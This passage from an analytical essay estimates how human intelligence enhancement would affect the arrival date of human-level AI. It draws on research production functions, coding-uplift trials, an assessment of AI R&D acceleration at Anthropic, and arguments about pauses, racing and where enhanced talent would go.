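Here *q* is computing power's share, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and research effort has an upper limit however much labour is added. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the simpler one with fixed exponents.

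The table shows research effort as a multiple of its starting level when labour grows and computing power doesn't. Labour's share starts at a third.

| *σ* | 10% more labour | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.033 | 1.30 | 3.2 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 1.032 | 1.26 | 2.2 | No ceiling |
| 0.7 | 1.032 | 1.23 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.024 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

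The value of *σ* is critical when forecasting what millions of AI researchers could do, but it hardly matters for modest human enhancement unless it is close to zero. In the first three rows, 10% more labour gives nearly the same result. If *σ* were exactly zero, extra labour would add nothing.

One of the two main estimates of *σ* for AI is about zero, and the other is 2.58. The higher estimate comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that computing power and researchers are substitutes.

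Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the largest models. Those models had grown so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing power became cheaper. This gave a *σ* of −0.10. A negative *σ* is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* near zero would mean that better researchers could achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

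Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and on some very strong assumptions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which leaves little chance of seeing companies replace experiments with researchers. With a different way of calculating the price of computing power, the first version's estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements. Cunningham's 2026 paper, which Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote, calls the results inconclusive.

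Estimates from the rest of the economy fall in between. A study of American manufacturing by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found a *σ* of 0.7 between labour and capital. Tom Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that *σ* for AI research is probably between about 0.8 and 1. He notes that estimates are higher over longer periods, when companies have time to reorganise around the inputs they have. Enhancement would spread over years or decades, so the long-run values are the relevant ones.

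Davidson's best argument against a value near zero is that algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years if experiments near the size of the largest training runs were indispensable, and he sees no sign that it has. Those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers can run far fewer experiments near that size than they could ten years ago. A commenter under his post adds that computing power for experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold since 2012, while the number of researchers has grown by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. If the two had to stay in proportion, it would be odd for them to have grown so differently without either becoming useless.

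However, some evidence favours the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some of the apparent gain from better research may therefore come from scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because researchers can already predict some results of large experiments from very small ones, but nobody knows how far that will continue to work.

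Near-zero substitution looks unlikely but possible, so a forecaster might use an *a* of about a third and allow perhaps a one-in-five chance that better researchers make almost no difference without more chips. AI companies could improve on this guess with little effort by asking their research managers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

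### The argument from exceptional ideas

All these calculations assume that one researcher with triple the usual productivity is equivalent to three ordinary researchers. That is reasonable for cleaning data or tuning a training run, but it could be badly wrong when progress depends on an idea that ordinary researchers would never have.

Ho and Whitfill raise the same problem for AI. They note that endless copies of GPT-2 would achieve little, and that there is hardly any data on whether being twice as smart is as good as having twice as many researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates ability from quantity in a model of automated research, where better technology can let AI do more of the same work with each chip or take on tasks that only people could do before. The tasks are complements, so doing more of an easy one can't make up for failing at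 a hard one. If human research has the same structure, a few people who can do the hardest tasks could contribute more than their effect on average ability suggests.

Enhancing a small group can also raise the number of exceptional people far more than it raises average ability. Suppose AI researchers' IQs follow a bell curve with a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 10. Out of 100,000 researchers, about 135 would be above 160. If 5% of the field gained 15 points, there would be about 460, more than three times as many, even though effective labour would rise by only 1.25%. If only people above 160 could find some necessary idea, and they would otherwise be expected to take ten years, the expected wait would fall to about three years.

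A small survey suggests that AI researchers think the quality of researchers matters a great deal. Davidson reports that Lifland and Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at an AI company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. With an exponent of a third, that would require the top employee to be 216 times as productive as the median. The eight researchers probably didn't believe that, so they must have thought that chips limit better researchers much less than they would limit additional researchers.

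Their answer implies that enhancement would have a larger effect. If the top employee is the best in a thousand, and 15 IQ points raise research ability by 0.45 standard deviations, as in the earlier example of the best AI researchers, a 15-point gain for everyone would make progress about 30% faster, compared with 8% for algorithms alone in the table based on company budgets. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and people imagining a company full of its best employee may forget that all those employees would compete for the same chips.

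The example with a threshold of 160 is also more favourable than the evidence warrants. The studies of gifted children and Olympiad contestants showed no sudden jump in achievement at any level of ability. Several groups also often pursue the same idea at once. The blogger Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, which may depend more on money and careful work than on genius. The argument from exceptional ideas is strongest where progress has stalled because nobody knows what to try.

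### Scaling and exploration

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen places AI research on a spectrum from "Red" to "Blue". Red research scales up ideas that have already shown promise, using large training runs, large budgets and many staff. Blue research explores new ideas, often with ordinary computers and a lot of theory. He thinks Red research is more likely to produce a sudden breakthrough to powerful AI at any given time, while Blue research contributes more in the long run.

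He expects enhancement to speed up Blue research more directly, because difficult ideas limit it more than money or labour do. The argument from exceptional people is most convincing here, and the chip bottleneck matters least. The averages and the bottleneck are a better guide to Red research. He also thinks that research on making AI more capable has plenty of work for people who are only somewhat smarter, so modest gains would still help.

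But Red research offers more money and status, so Benson-Tilsen expects it to attract many enhanced people, which could give it a large indirect boost. That would also leave fewer of them for the exploratory work where their abilities would matter most. He wrote the essay to look for ways that enhancement could be dangerous and doesn't endorse every argument in it, but this one fits how AI companies already recruit.

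The distinction links *m* to the date of human-level AI. If scaling current methods is enough, human-level AI will probably arrive early, before many enhanced people can work on it, and chips will limit what they add. If it still hasn't arrived by the 2050s, the most likely reason is that scaling fell short and the field needs new ideas. Enhanced researchers would then have more time to contribute and a larger effect on the pace of progress.

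For example, suppose again that a third of AI researchers gain 15 IQ points. In a future where scaling works, with an exponent of 1/3 and algorithms responsible for 40% of progress, *m* is about 1.01. In a future that depends on exploration, the exponent might be 0.8 and nearly all the remaining progress might come from new ideas, which gives an initial *m* of about 1.07. A forecaster who samples many possible futures should give higher values of *m* to those in which AI arrives late, instead of using one average for all.

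## AI tools as the enhancement that current forecasts include

Forecasters who leave out human enhancement still expect researchers to become more productive, because they expect AI tools to keep improving. By the 2050s, AI may be doing most of the work that enhanced people would have done.

### Coding and research taste

The AI Futures Project's model is a feedback loop in which AI contributes to coding and to research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results mean.

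The loop starts with effective compute, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. AI and human programmers supply coding labour, which together with chips determines how many experiments a company can run. The forecasters multiply that number by research taste to get research effort. More research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Higher efficiency means more effective compute, so the next AI codes better and has better research taste.

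Research taste has more influence than coding because a shortage of chips doesn't limit it in the same way. If the number of experiments rises with the cube root of coding labour, doubling research effort takes eight times as much coding labour but only twice as much research taste.

To use the model, the forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation will take. They originally based this estimate on METR's time horizons, which measure the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they looked for another method because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, and people disagree about whether the trend will accelerate. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, and also have a method based on AI companies' revenue.

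They extrapolate uplift minus one, the part of a programmer's speed that AI has added. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, that part is 0.5. If that part doubles every six months, programmers are twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and nine times as fast after two years. In the full model, the doubling speeds up as full automation approaches. The AI Futures Project models the share of coding tasks that are automated as an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, because a curve with a ceiling of exactly 100% would never reach it, always leaving some important coding for people.

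In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues kept this model but discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's new estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic. In the median remaining future, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. This is an inference from the model, and nobody has directly tested how AI's taste compares with researchers'.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research taste as one skill. The paper therefore uses the model only to predict when AI will automate research, and notes that later progress could be faster than the model implies if superhuman taste makes research much more efficient.

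Earlier models represented research in even less detail. In Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), AI takes over a growing share of cognitive tasks, in research and in the wider economy, as developers train it with more effective compute. This automation then speeds up work on software and chips. Davidson's best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them. His model doesn't represent research taste separately, and the ability of its human researchers stays constant.

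### Trials with programmers

In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, and still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%. Their error is a reason for great caution about surveys that ask people how much AI speeds up their work.

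In a late-2025 follow-up with better tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Neither result was clearly different from zero, with ranges from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger, because some developers kept tasks out of the experiment that they no longer wanted to do without AI. Such trials get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

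Larger studies count what programmers produce instead of timing them. Kevin Cui and colleagues (2025) combined three field experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another company, and found that access to a coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%. Hao He and colleagues (2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that hadn't. The adopters added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the increase had disappeared after two months, while their code remained more complex and continued to trigger more automated quality warnings. Both studies used tools that are now well out of date, so their estimates are weak evidence about current AI. But the second study's results are a good reason not to measure progress by the amount of code people write.

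### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had AI tools. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Some of the extra code may be worse, but there would be a gap even if every line were as good as before. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, explain it with three ways of measuring how much AI helps:

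- Uplift on old tasks compares how long someone's former work takes with and without AI.
- Uplift in value measures how much more useful work the person does in the same time.
- Uplift on new tasks compares how long their present work takes with AI and how long it would have taken without it.

Uplift in value always lies between the other two. For example, suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half thinking about results, and the value of her work depends equally on both. AI makes her coding eight times as fast. If she keeps dividing her time equally, she produces eight times as much code and the same amount of thought. Her old work now takes 56% of the time, an uplift of 1.8. Her new work would have taken 4.5 times as long without AI. The value of her work rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, even though she could accurately report producing eight times as much code.

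The gap is widest for what Cunningham and Whitfill call Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick. A researcher might use AI to build, in ten minutes, an interactive chart that would have taken her a week. She would never have spent a week on it, so the time saved overstates what she gained. For this reason, METR (2026) asked technical workers separate survey questions about how much AI had changed their speed and how much it had changed the value of their work.

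OpenAI's measurements have the same problem. The investor Tunguz notes that a fortyfold increase in the company's spending on computing power for its agents bought about three times as many hours of work. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that its overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as these figures.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

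The best evidence on the speed of AI research as a whole comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly fifteen Anthropic employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and included the company's unreleased models.

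Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

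The result depends a lot on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own reservations that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where progress may be faster than on other tasks, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

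Even so, the finding was larger than many people expected. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### From productive staff to faster progress

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the figure staff had reported with a previous model a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had given them quickly in informal polls.

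Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, and stressed that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If half of all progress comes from larger training runs, which AI tools don't speed up, then algorithms must be improving 2.4 times as fast. If the pace of that improvement rises with the cube root of labour, as company budgets suggest, researchers would have to be about 14 times as productive. If so, the staff's answers are about right. It is at least as likely that research responds more strongly to labour than budgets suggest, or that 1.7 is too high.

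Earlier in the year, researchers disagreed about how much higher productivity speeds up research. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that research and development would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, which means that each doubling of productivity makes it 47% faster. Anthropic had previously reported a fourfold productivity gain among its staff and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. By that estimate, each doubling of productivity speeds up progress by only 14%. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate and predicts that a fortyfold speed-up in labour would do much more than double progress.

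The same conversion applies to human enhancement. The best guess is that a gain of 15 IQ points would raise each researcher's output by 25%. If every researcher gained that much, research would go 4% faster on Anthropic's figures and 13% faster on METR's guess. Better data on AI uplift would therefore help to estimate the last of the five links, from research output to AI progress, even though nobody has enhanced a researcher. The comparison is imperfect because AI tools have so far mostly supplied extra labour, and the better judgement of enhanced researchers might be worth more.

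### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI could speed up research once, with little further gain, or each improvement could make the next one come sooner. Which happens depends on the exponents in the research production function: *a* for labour, *b* for computing power and *d* for how much harder ideas become to find.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A* raised to the power *a* − *d*, and progress accelerates only if *a* is larger than *d*. If more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs in the same proportion, the chips can run more experiments too, and progress accelerates if *a* + *b* is larger than *d*, or equivalently if the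 return to research, *r*, is above 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates *r* at about 1, which is on the border between acceleration and slowdown even in the more favourable case. At that value, progress slows down if experiments don't get cheaper, *a* is a third and *d* is 1. But other estimates of *r* are higher, and the calculation assumes that AI researchers only become more numerous. If they also develop better research taste, acceleration could continue with a lower *r*. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

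### Why forecasters model AI and leave out people

AI tools reach researchers almost immediately. Anthropic finished training three new internal models between July and October 2026, and its staff were reporting on the effect of the most capable one in October. A new drug would probably take more than ten years to reach researchers, and selected children would take about 25 years to become researchers themselves.

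The ability to copy AI models widens the gap between AI tools and biological enhancement. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow and apply any improvement to all of them. Each enhanced child, by contrast, needs their own embryo, upbringing and education. A drug is easier to distribute, but it can't increase the number of researchers.

The feedback is also much faster for AI. With embryo selection, each round of improvement by enhanced scientists would take a generation. If AI companies produced a better model every four months, they would go through about 75 rounds in the 25 years it takes a child to grow up.

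Forecasters can also measure the uplift from AI tools. Their data is poor, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 even after an investigation inside the company, but it improves with every new model. The comparable data on human enhancement consists of short trials of stimulants and studies of people born with different abilities.

The delay justifies leaving enhancement out of a forecast of early arrival, but not out of one with a median in the 2050s. The lack of data makes any estimate of enhancement's effect uncertain, but leaving it out assumes the effect is zero. A better reason to expect a small effect in the 2050s is that AI may be doing most of the research by then.

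### When AI does most of the research

Suppose that from 2055 a third of AI researchers have an extra 15 IQ points and each produces 25% more, which raises total human output by 8.3%. Suppose also that AI can replace human research labour of any kind, that the pace of research rises with the cube root of total labour, and that human-level AI would otherwise arrive in 2065.

| Share of research labour that people supply | Extra research labour | Extra pace | Human-level AI arrives earlier by |
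|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.3% | 2.7% | 3 months |
| 10% | 0.83% | 0.28% | 10 days |
| 1% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 1 day |

If AI supplies 99% of the labour, the effect of the same enhancement almost disappears.

The result is different if people do something that AI can't. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, of which 90 go to work that AI can learn and 10 to judgement that it can't. Enhanced researchers who are 25% faster at judgement finish it in 98 days, a gain of 2%. Now suppose AI does its part 100 times as fast as people. The project takes 10.9 days with ordinary researchers and 8.9 with enhanced ones. Enhancement now makes the project 22% faster, because judgement takes up most of the remaining time. The example leaves out time spent waiting for experiments, which would reduce the gain.

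AI can remove most of this advantage without surpassing the best researchers. In the earlier example of the best AI researchers, giving everyone 15 more IQ points raised research ability by 22%. If everyone whose judgement is worse than AI's follows its advice, and AI's judgement matches the median researcher's, the average gain falls to 15%, because some people would have done just as well by asking the AI. The gain falls to 2% if AI is as good as the best researcher in 20, and to less than 0.1% if it is as good as the best in a thousand.

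According to McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers, but METR also saw signs that AI would soon do more without them. If AI's research taste did match a median researcher's in September 2026, it is hard to see why it would stay below the best researchers' until the 2050s.

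One strong reply is that human-level AI can, by definition, do nearly all cognitive work, so if it hasn't arrived by 2055, people must still be better than AI at something important. That could be the judgement that AI research needs, and AI's lack of it could be the reason for the delay. But people's advantage could also lie outside AI research. AI might do all the research and still be held up by a shortage of chips or by the difficulty of the problem, in which case enhanced researchers would make almost no difference.

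A forecaster can weight each of these futures by its probability. With a third of researchers enhanced, as in the table, the 100-day project goes about 8% faster if human judgement is scarce, which would move a 2065 date eight or nine months earlier. If the chance that judgement is scarce is one in four, and enhancement otherwise has no effect, the expected gain is about two months, slightly less than the three months in the table for a world where people do all the research.

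## Ways enhancement could delay AI

People with enhanced intelligence might delay human-level AI if they persuaded governments to restrict AI, gave people less reason to want it, or chose to work on something else. Every estimate so far is based on the assumption that they would bring it sooner.

Benson-Tilsen has written the fullest case for each side. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA, his term for enhancement) would lower the risk of extinction from AI. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives the opposite case. Neither essay forecasts a date, and enhancement could make AI both safer and earlier.

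One of his arguments uses the reversal test, a method Bostrom helped devise for checking whether people simply prefer things as they are. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the best, so more intelligence would probably reduce the risk. But the same test suggests that enhancement would bring AI sooner. If every AI researcher lost 15 IQ points tomorrow, few people would expect human-level AI to arrive earlier. Anyone who expects enhancement to delay AI has to identify another effect of higher intelligence that outweighs people's greater output.

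### Seeing the danger and stopping

Benson-Tilsen expects sufficiently clever AI researchers to be more cautious. He argues that most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die, so they would stop if they understood that AI would kill everyone, and that cleverer people can work out consequences more easily. For example, someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood can look at the first thousand cases of an epidemic and know how soon to worry. He accepts that very clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Understanding a danger, in his view, makes it concrete, which is why anyone who knows how HIV spreads would recoil from a used needle even though the virus is invisible.

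Enhancement could delay AI by helping researchers see its dangers and stop, but only if AI is as dangerous as feared. If it isn't, cleverer researchers might see that too, and go faster. Seeing the danger also has to be enough to make people stop, and so far it hasn't been. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three companies went on building more capable systems. A company that stops alone falls behind its competitors, however clever its managers are.

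A comment under *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises a similar doubt about clever people in general. The commenter, who assumes an IQ of 145, first estimated that about 11 million people score higher, then lowered the estimate to 7.5 million. Almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risks of AI, so the commenter concludes that intelligence improves strategic judgement surprisingly little. That may be too pessimistic, since most people leave most problems to specialists, and someone who never works on AI could still vote to restrict it.

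Enhanced people could also discourage AI researchers without joining them. Benson-Tilsen says that researchers can currently dismiss warnings from clever outsiders by saying that those outsiders don't understand AI. That would be harder if many people who were obviously cleverer and better informed nearly all said that nobody should build it. But this kind of pressure would require many enhanced experts to agree, so it probably couldn't happen until well after the first of them started work.

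In part 2, he doubts that enhancement would help regulators as much as it would help AI researchers. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger, but explaining it takes a lot of work. Politicians need time to understand it and negotiate, and most of the people involved would not be enhanced. AI researchers might get better at avoiding the rules, as tax evaders and media pirates do. Officials can detect a large data centre by the power it uses, but they can't detect a few theorists with ordinary computers that way. A political fight over enhancement could also distract people from AI.

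Even so, a small effect on politics could cancel out the effect on research. In an earlier example, enhancing a third of AI researchers from 2055 brought human-level AI forward from 2065 by three months. If enhanced people also made a ten-year pause 2.5 percentage points more likely, the average date would become three months later again. The median would hardly change, because all the delay falls in a few scenarios. Nobody can estimate the chance of a pause to within 2.5 points, so it is hard to be sure whether enhancement would make the average date earlier or later.

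### Abundance without AI

People who want to build AI often promise cures for diseases, longer lives and cheap energy. Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of enhanced people were already providing these things, there would be less reason to take the risk of building AI, and anyone who wanted to build it for other reasons would find that harder to justify in public. In the discussion under his EA Forum post *New cause area* (2026), which asks readers to take enhancement seriously, he calls this a big contribution that his critics overlook.

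One reader replied that it isn't a real contribution, because developers aren't worried about a shortage of people with high IQs. The reader wrote that developers are trying to build AI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper, easier to control and better at solving problems than the cleverest people, and available much sooner. Another reader thought that even if enhancement showed that nobody needed AI, society would probably still pursue it if it could arrive first.

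Benson-Tilsen's answer is mainly about the public. A company asked to stop can say that someone else would build AI anyway. A global ban would remove that excuse, but opponents would then point to the cures that people were giving up. Enhancement would give the ban's supporters a reply. He says he is quite uncertain why developers pursue AI and what would make them stop.

The first reader is probably right about companies. They sell cheap cognitive work to businesses, and a generation of brilliant biologists would compete with little of that work. The argument about the public is better, but it requires the cures to exist, or look very likely, before AI arrives. A few thousand gifted schoolchildren wouldn't persuade many voters to give up a treatment that AI might produce within ten years. The promise would be more convincing if AI progress had already stalled for decades.

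Benson-Tilsen also thinks a richer society would have more time and money for monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties. As evidence, he cites the long trend towards better health, less war and more generous welfare. But the same centuries of growth produced computers and the money to train AI on them, so greater wealth has so far come with faster AI progress.

### Where the talent would go

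Enhanced people who choose other careers delay AI only if they would otherwise have worked on it. Let *p* be the chance that someone does AI research without enhancement, and *p*′ the chance with it. Their expected contribution changes from *p* to *kp*′, where *k* is the productivity multiplier, so AI research loses labour only if

*p*′/*p* < 1/*k*.

The best guess for a gain of 15 IQ points is a *k* of 1.25. If a drug gave AI researchers that gain, the field would lose effective labour only if more than a fifth of them left as a result.

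Abler children are more likely to go into technical research, so enhanced children would have to avoid AI even more strongly to delay it. If enhancement doubled the number who became technical researchers and made each of them 25% more productive, the share of these researchers choosing AI would have to fall by more than 60%. A doubling is about the difference between SMPY groups 16 IQ points apart.

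Benson-Tilsen suspects that some clever children are drawn to AI because bullying or isolation has left them looking for ambitious projects they can pursue alone. If enhancement gave them more peers, they might prefer to do science together rather than try to build an AI scientist. He calls this quite speculative and says the proportion affected could be 4% or 40%. If that share of today's AI researchers had gone into other work, algorithms would improve 1.4% or 16% more slowly, respectively, assuming the pace is proportional to the cube root of labour.

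His reasons for expecting the opposite are better supported. AI offers money and status, and he thinks clever people may be especially attracted to technical puzzles. AI companies have recently attracted many people despite constant warnings of danger, and enhanced children would grow up with the same warnings and salaries. He also worries that people who use a controversial technology on themselves or their children may be less inclined to follow rules in general.

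Enhanced people might instead work on making AI safe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects enhancement to speed up technology broadly, including both machine intelligence and the methods for controlling it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, agrees that it would speed up both, but thinks safety might gain more, because developers could build AI by trial and error but might need foresight and mathematical ability to make it safe. More intelligent people might also be more likely to see why AI safety matters.

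*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives several reasons why safety research might gain less from enhancement than AI research. Safety researchers have fewer informative experiments to run, their ideas are harder to combine, and they can't divide the work among many people as easily. Benson-Tilsen thinks safety research benefits mainly from extremely clever people, while modest gains in intelligence would also help AI research. If so, the few IQ points available from embryo selection today would mostly help AI research.

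The balance between faster safety research and faster AI research matters a great deal for safety but much less for when AI arrives. If enhancement makes safety research 50% faster and AI research 10% faster, AI still arrives sooner. Safety research can even speed up AI. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, which also made chatbots much more useful to customers. Safety research would delay AI mainly by taking people away from other AI work, or by finding something alarming enough to make a company or government stop AI development.

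### Hurrying before anyone is enhanced

The prospect of enhanced people could affect AI research long before any of them start work. Benson-Tilsen suggests AI developers might hurry because they fear enhanced people will replace or stop them. Governments might also speed up AI development if a rival country were enhancing its population and not sharing the technology.

A small racing effect could speed up AI as much as enhancement itself, because it would last longer. If fear of enhanced rivals made AI research 1.25% faster from 2035 to 2055, human-level AI would arrive three months before its baseline date of 2065, the same gain as in the example where a third of researchers were enhanced.

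Companies seem unlikely to react this way. They are already competing with rivals whose next model may be months away, and a child who might become a rival in 25 years adds little to that pressure. Governments sometimes plan that far ahead, but they would have to believe that the enhancement programme would work and that they couldn't copy it. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone, which would remove much of the reason to race.

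The prospect of human enhancement could also make people wait to build advanced AI. McAleese argues that if enhancement would make AI safer, this is another reason to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and let more competent descendants manage its creation. People who trust the enhanced generation would want to wait for it, but those who expect to lose power to it would want to build superintelligence before it arrives.

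Some research into enhancement could also help AI directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the world must stop AI development. In a footnote to *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, they ask whether a partial understanding of how the brain stores thoughts and experiences would inspire AI researchers before biologists could finish their work. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide, summarises Bostrom's similar concern that an attempt to copy a human brain in software might produce brain-inspired AI instead. This concern applies to advanced implants but hardly to embryo selection, which doesn't require knowing how the brain works.

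### How a pause gives enhancement time

A long pause in AI development could give enhanced people time to grow up before human-level AI arrives. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a detailed proposal for a delay. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he still wants the growth AI could bring, but that getting it means avoiding the risks.

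A ten-year pause would be long enough for a drug but not for genetic enhancement, since a child conceived in 2027 would be only 12 in 2040. In a comment under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen says that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five to ten years. If that work began with a pause in 2028, children who started research at 20 to 25 would do so between 2053 and 2063. The pause would have to last 25 to 35 years, and longer if large numbers of researchers had to be enhanced.

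Even then, the pause would have a far larger effect on the date than enhancement would. Suppose that AI would have arrived in year *X*, but all work on it stops in year *S* for *P* years. Without enhancement, AI arrives in year *X* + *P*. If enhanced researchers are ready when work resumes, they complete the remaining *X* − *S* years of work *m* times as fast, and AI arrives in year

*S* + *P* + (*X* − *S*)/*m*.

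As with any speed-up, enhanced people can't save more time than the remaining work would have taken, here *X* − *S* years, however long the pause lasts. The table shows an example in which human-level AI would have arrived in 2032 without restrictions, restrictions start in 2028, and enhanced people begin work in 2055.

| Restrictions from 2028 | AI arrives without enhancement | Earlier if research is 3% faster | Earlier if research is 50% faster |
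|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2032 | No change | No change |
| Complete halt for 10 years | 2042 | No change | No change |
| Complete halt for 30 years | 2062 | 6 weeks | 16 months |
| Steady slowdown with the same end date | 2062 | 2.4 months | 28 months |

Enhancement saves more time in the slowdown because seven years of slow work remain in 2055, compared with four years of normal work after the halt. But this depends on how governments enforce the slowdown. If they limit the number of chips, better researchers can still make faster progress with the chips they have. If they set a schedule for how capable AI may become, better researchers would reach each limit sooner but then have to wait.

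Most forecasters would give a 30-year halt a low probability. If someone gave it a 20% chance and otherwise expected AI in 2032, their mean date would be 2038, but their median would still be 2032. If research ran 3% faster after the halt, the mean would be only eight or nine days earlier.

A halt might not stop all progress, because researchers could continue theoretical work that needs little computing power. Enhancement should help this kind of work most. Less work would then remain when the halt ended, or someone might build AI before it ended.

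### Enhancing people during a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares propose using a halt in AI development to enhance human intelligence. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they suggest enhancing researchers until some are a step or two beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. They hope such people could tell a real solution for making superintelligence safe from one that only sounds convincing.

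Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". In their view, enhanced researchers would need years or decades, and couldn't beat AI companies that might finish in six years. They compare trying to keep up with AI by enhancing people to trying to build a cyborg horse with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. They are very uncertain whether their plan would work, and recommend that governments invest in other options as well.

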